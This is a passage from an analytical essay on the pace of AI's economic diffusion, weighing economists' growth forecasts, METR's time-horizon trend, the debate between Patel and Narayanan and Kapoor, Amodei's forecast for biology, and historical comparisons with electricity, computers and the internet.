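| 2025–29, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

The economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, yet expected economic growth barely above its recent average of 2.4%. They most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason, and pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. The electricity example is questionable, because most of the delay came from factories that electrified late.

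Researchers disagree about why growth forecasts differ so much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says they differ largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, while most economists do not. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking participants to assume the same AI progress, and much of the disagreement remained. They conclude that experts differ mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Their method gives better evidence than comparing papers with different assumptions, but the sample is small. They invited 4,866 experts, and the final results include only 121.

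In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Since a machine that can do every task can do every job, the 69-year gap reflects how people respond to wording more than it reflects diffusion. This casts doubt on the explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) that the later date also requires economic deployment.

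### Reasons to expect a long delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, which takes people and institutions time. A laboratory can improve a model within months, but a hospital that wants to rely on it must learn where it fails, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, especially where errors are dangerous.

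Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits drug manufacturing well, as the failed forecasts for continuous production show, but it fits programming at AI companies badly. It is therefore more useful for comparing industries than for predicting a single date for AI's effect on the whole economy.

Another argument for delay is that the slowest step limits output. If an engineer spends 40% of the time writing code, AI that only writes code can raise the engineer's output by at most 67%. Making that part ten times faster already raises output by 56%, so further improvement at coding adds little unless AI also learns to do some of the other 60% of the work.

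In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong makes a similar argument about reading and writing at work. If AI lets everyone write three times as fast, everyone has three times as much to read, and only people who spent more than three-quarters of their time writing save time. His arithmetic assumes that each person writes no more than before while everyone else writes three times as much, which can't be true of everyone. Still, faster writing can create work for readers. DeLong endorses Acemoglu's forecast of small gains, but he wrote when about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. He also described the assistants of the time as "glorified autocomplete engines", which no longer describes AI that can complete long programming tasks by itself.

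### What could shorten it

AI users need little new equipment. This mainly shortens the time before first use and does less to speed up the reorganisation that follows. Companies that want AI to control factory machinery may still need sensors and robots.

AI can also do some of its own integration work, such as connecting databases, rewriting old software and drafting training material. In the Goldman Sachs study of past computing, about two-thirds of the spending that had to accompany new hardware went on software and databases, work that AI is now good at. If AI made that part almost free, firms would still have to pay for the remaining third, which is mostly reorganisation. For example, managers would still have to decide who loses authority over a schedule, even when an AI agent can write the new scheduling program in an afternoon.

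New firms can avoid this problem because they have no old routines to change. According to Esposito and Zhang, American firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of private-sector workers by 1998. New firms can remake much of an economy, but in the computer era this took about twenty years.

AI may change business models faster than earlier technologies did. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies which found that firm formation rose by 10% to 20% in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. But by early 2026, industries more exposed to AI had not gained more jobs at newly opened workplaces than less exposed industries had. The new firms may be too young to have hired many people, or they may not need many. A firm of five people that takes customers from a firm of fifty would have a large effect on its industry but would barely change payroll figures.

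### Whether slow adoption means AI isn't good enough

In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's economic effect is small because models lack abilities, and that people cite slow diffusion to excuse this. If a model could do an employee's job, he said, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people, because it could read all the company's files within minutes and its copies would share its skills. He thinks models mainly lack a person's ability to keep learning on the job.

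His comparison with hiring works best for AI that can replace a whole worker, since a new employee fits into an existing job. A tool that speeds up part of a job often requires other changes, which firms can be slow to make even when the tool clearly works. For example, the football makers in Sialkot mostly ignored a free die that cut their costs.

If missing capability were the main obstacle, better models should bring a jump in adoption. The evaluator METR measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to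 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, while the share of American firms using AI grew by less than half in the year to November 2026. This difference may be weaker evidence against Patel than it seems. A firm that moves from a chatbot to a team of agents counts as one user both times, so the survey could miss a large change in how much work AI does. Time horizons may also leave out the abilities that firms are waiting for.

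There is good evidence that AI tests based on easily checked tasks leave out some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI developers can train a model on thousands of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but a company may not know for a year whether a new strategy was good.

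AI agents also do worse on real work than the time horizons suggest. OpenAI found that, without human help, they completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them (reported by Udinmwen, 2026, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

Firms usually need AI to succeed at a task more than half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with estimates based on METR's tests. The estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, and some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible, which would make agents look worse than they are. Still, the gap supports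 Patel's view that AI often can't yet do what employers need.

The gap matters more for forecasts if it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so performance on real work would be only about 18 months behind METR's measure if both improved at the same rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. If that continues, METR's trend will be a poor guide to when firms can hand whole jobs to AI.

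### How far to trust the trend

METR's time horizon trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

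It is harder to know how long the pace will last. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over its full set of models, almost twice the latest figure of 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028 at the faster pace and in early 2030 at the slower one.

AI's help with AI research could keep the pace high. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but it expects bottlenecks to keep overall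 progress below the growth in those measures.

Forecasts from such trends have been badly wrong before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. METR's trend at least measures directly what AI can do, but neither extrapolation shows how soon firms will change.

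Even so, recent progress makes part of the economists' survey look out of date. In the slow scenario, which they gave a 39% chance, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By METR's measure, AI passed that level in 2026. Freelance jobs are messier than test tasks, and the scenario also covers robots and other fields, so AI may not have passed the scenario as a whole. But anyone who still expects slow progress in software needs to explain why the test results won't carry over to paid work.

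### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to spread quickly but not instantly. He told Patel in a February 2026 interview that AI was spreading much faster than earlier technologies, but that large companies still had to put it through legal, security and purchasing reviews. His company profits from fast adoption, but there is evidence for both parts of his claim. AI took over most of Anthropic's code writing within two years, while most American firms still reported no AI use.

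In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That period begins when AI becomes more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, not in 2024.

Drug trials are the main difficulty for Amodei's forecast. A drug that entered trials on the first day of his period would typically be approved after about nine years, leaving researchers no time to learn from its results and develop a successor. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug can move much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

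Amodei is right that a trial needs fewer patients to prove a large effect. But the vaccine trials also depended on widespread infection, and no one-year trial can show that a drug prevents cancer from returning for five years, however effective the drug is. His forecast is more plausible if "progress" means laboratory discoveries than if it means approved treatments, because most of the gain in approved treatments would probably arrive after his ten years.

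### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang also compare how quickly electricity, computers, the internet and AI spread. They measure each from what they call the first usable product. For electricity this is the power line from Niagara Falls in 1896, and for computers it is the first mass-market PCs in 1977. For the internet it is the opening to commerce in 1995, and for AI it is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

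With the years counted this way, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs after seven years. The internet reached 42% after six years, and computers took sixteen years to reach 46%. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI is spreading quickly, but not at an unprecedented speed.

GPT-2 is a debatable counterpart to the PCs of 1977, which were finished products that ordinary people could buy and use. Few businesses could do anything useful with GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang also give dates for each technology's scientific breakthrough and for the product that made it a mass standard, so readers can redo the comparison with those dates.

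| Clock starts at | Computers, years to 46% of workers | Generative AI, years to 45% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (microprocessor, 1971; the image-recognition program AlexNet, 2012) | 22 | 13.5 |
| First usable product (1977 PCs; GPT-2, 2019) | 16 | 7 |
| Mass standard (IBM PC, 1981; ChatGPT, 2022) | 12 | 3.5 |

AI spread faster than computers in every row, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. The comparison with the internet depends much more on the starting date. AI spread at about the same pace as the internet when measured from GPT-2's release, but took little more than half as long when measured from ChatGPT's. The result also depends slightly on the end date, because the share of workers using AI had slipped to 40.5% by August 2026.

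Measuring from the Niagara line makes electricity's adoption look faster than it does in other histories. Motors reached half of factory capacity about 23 years after that line, but about 36 years after the first motor drove factory machines. Measuring electricity from a late date and AI from an early one makes the two technologies look more alike.

The choice of measure affects the comparison even more than the choice of starting date. The figure for AI counts anyone who uses it for work, however little, while the figure for electricity is the share of factory power that motors supplied. Motors supplied a tenth of that power eight years after Niagara. American workers spent about 6% of their working hours using AI seven years after GPT-2. Hours and horsepower aren't directly comparable, and hours of use leave out the large amount of work AI can now do while nobody is using it. But on the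 closest available measure of how much work each technology was doing, AI was not clearly ahead of electricity, even though its number of users had grown much faster.
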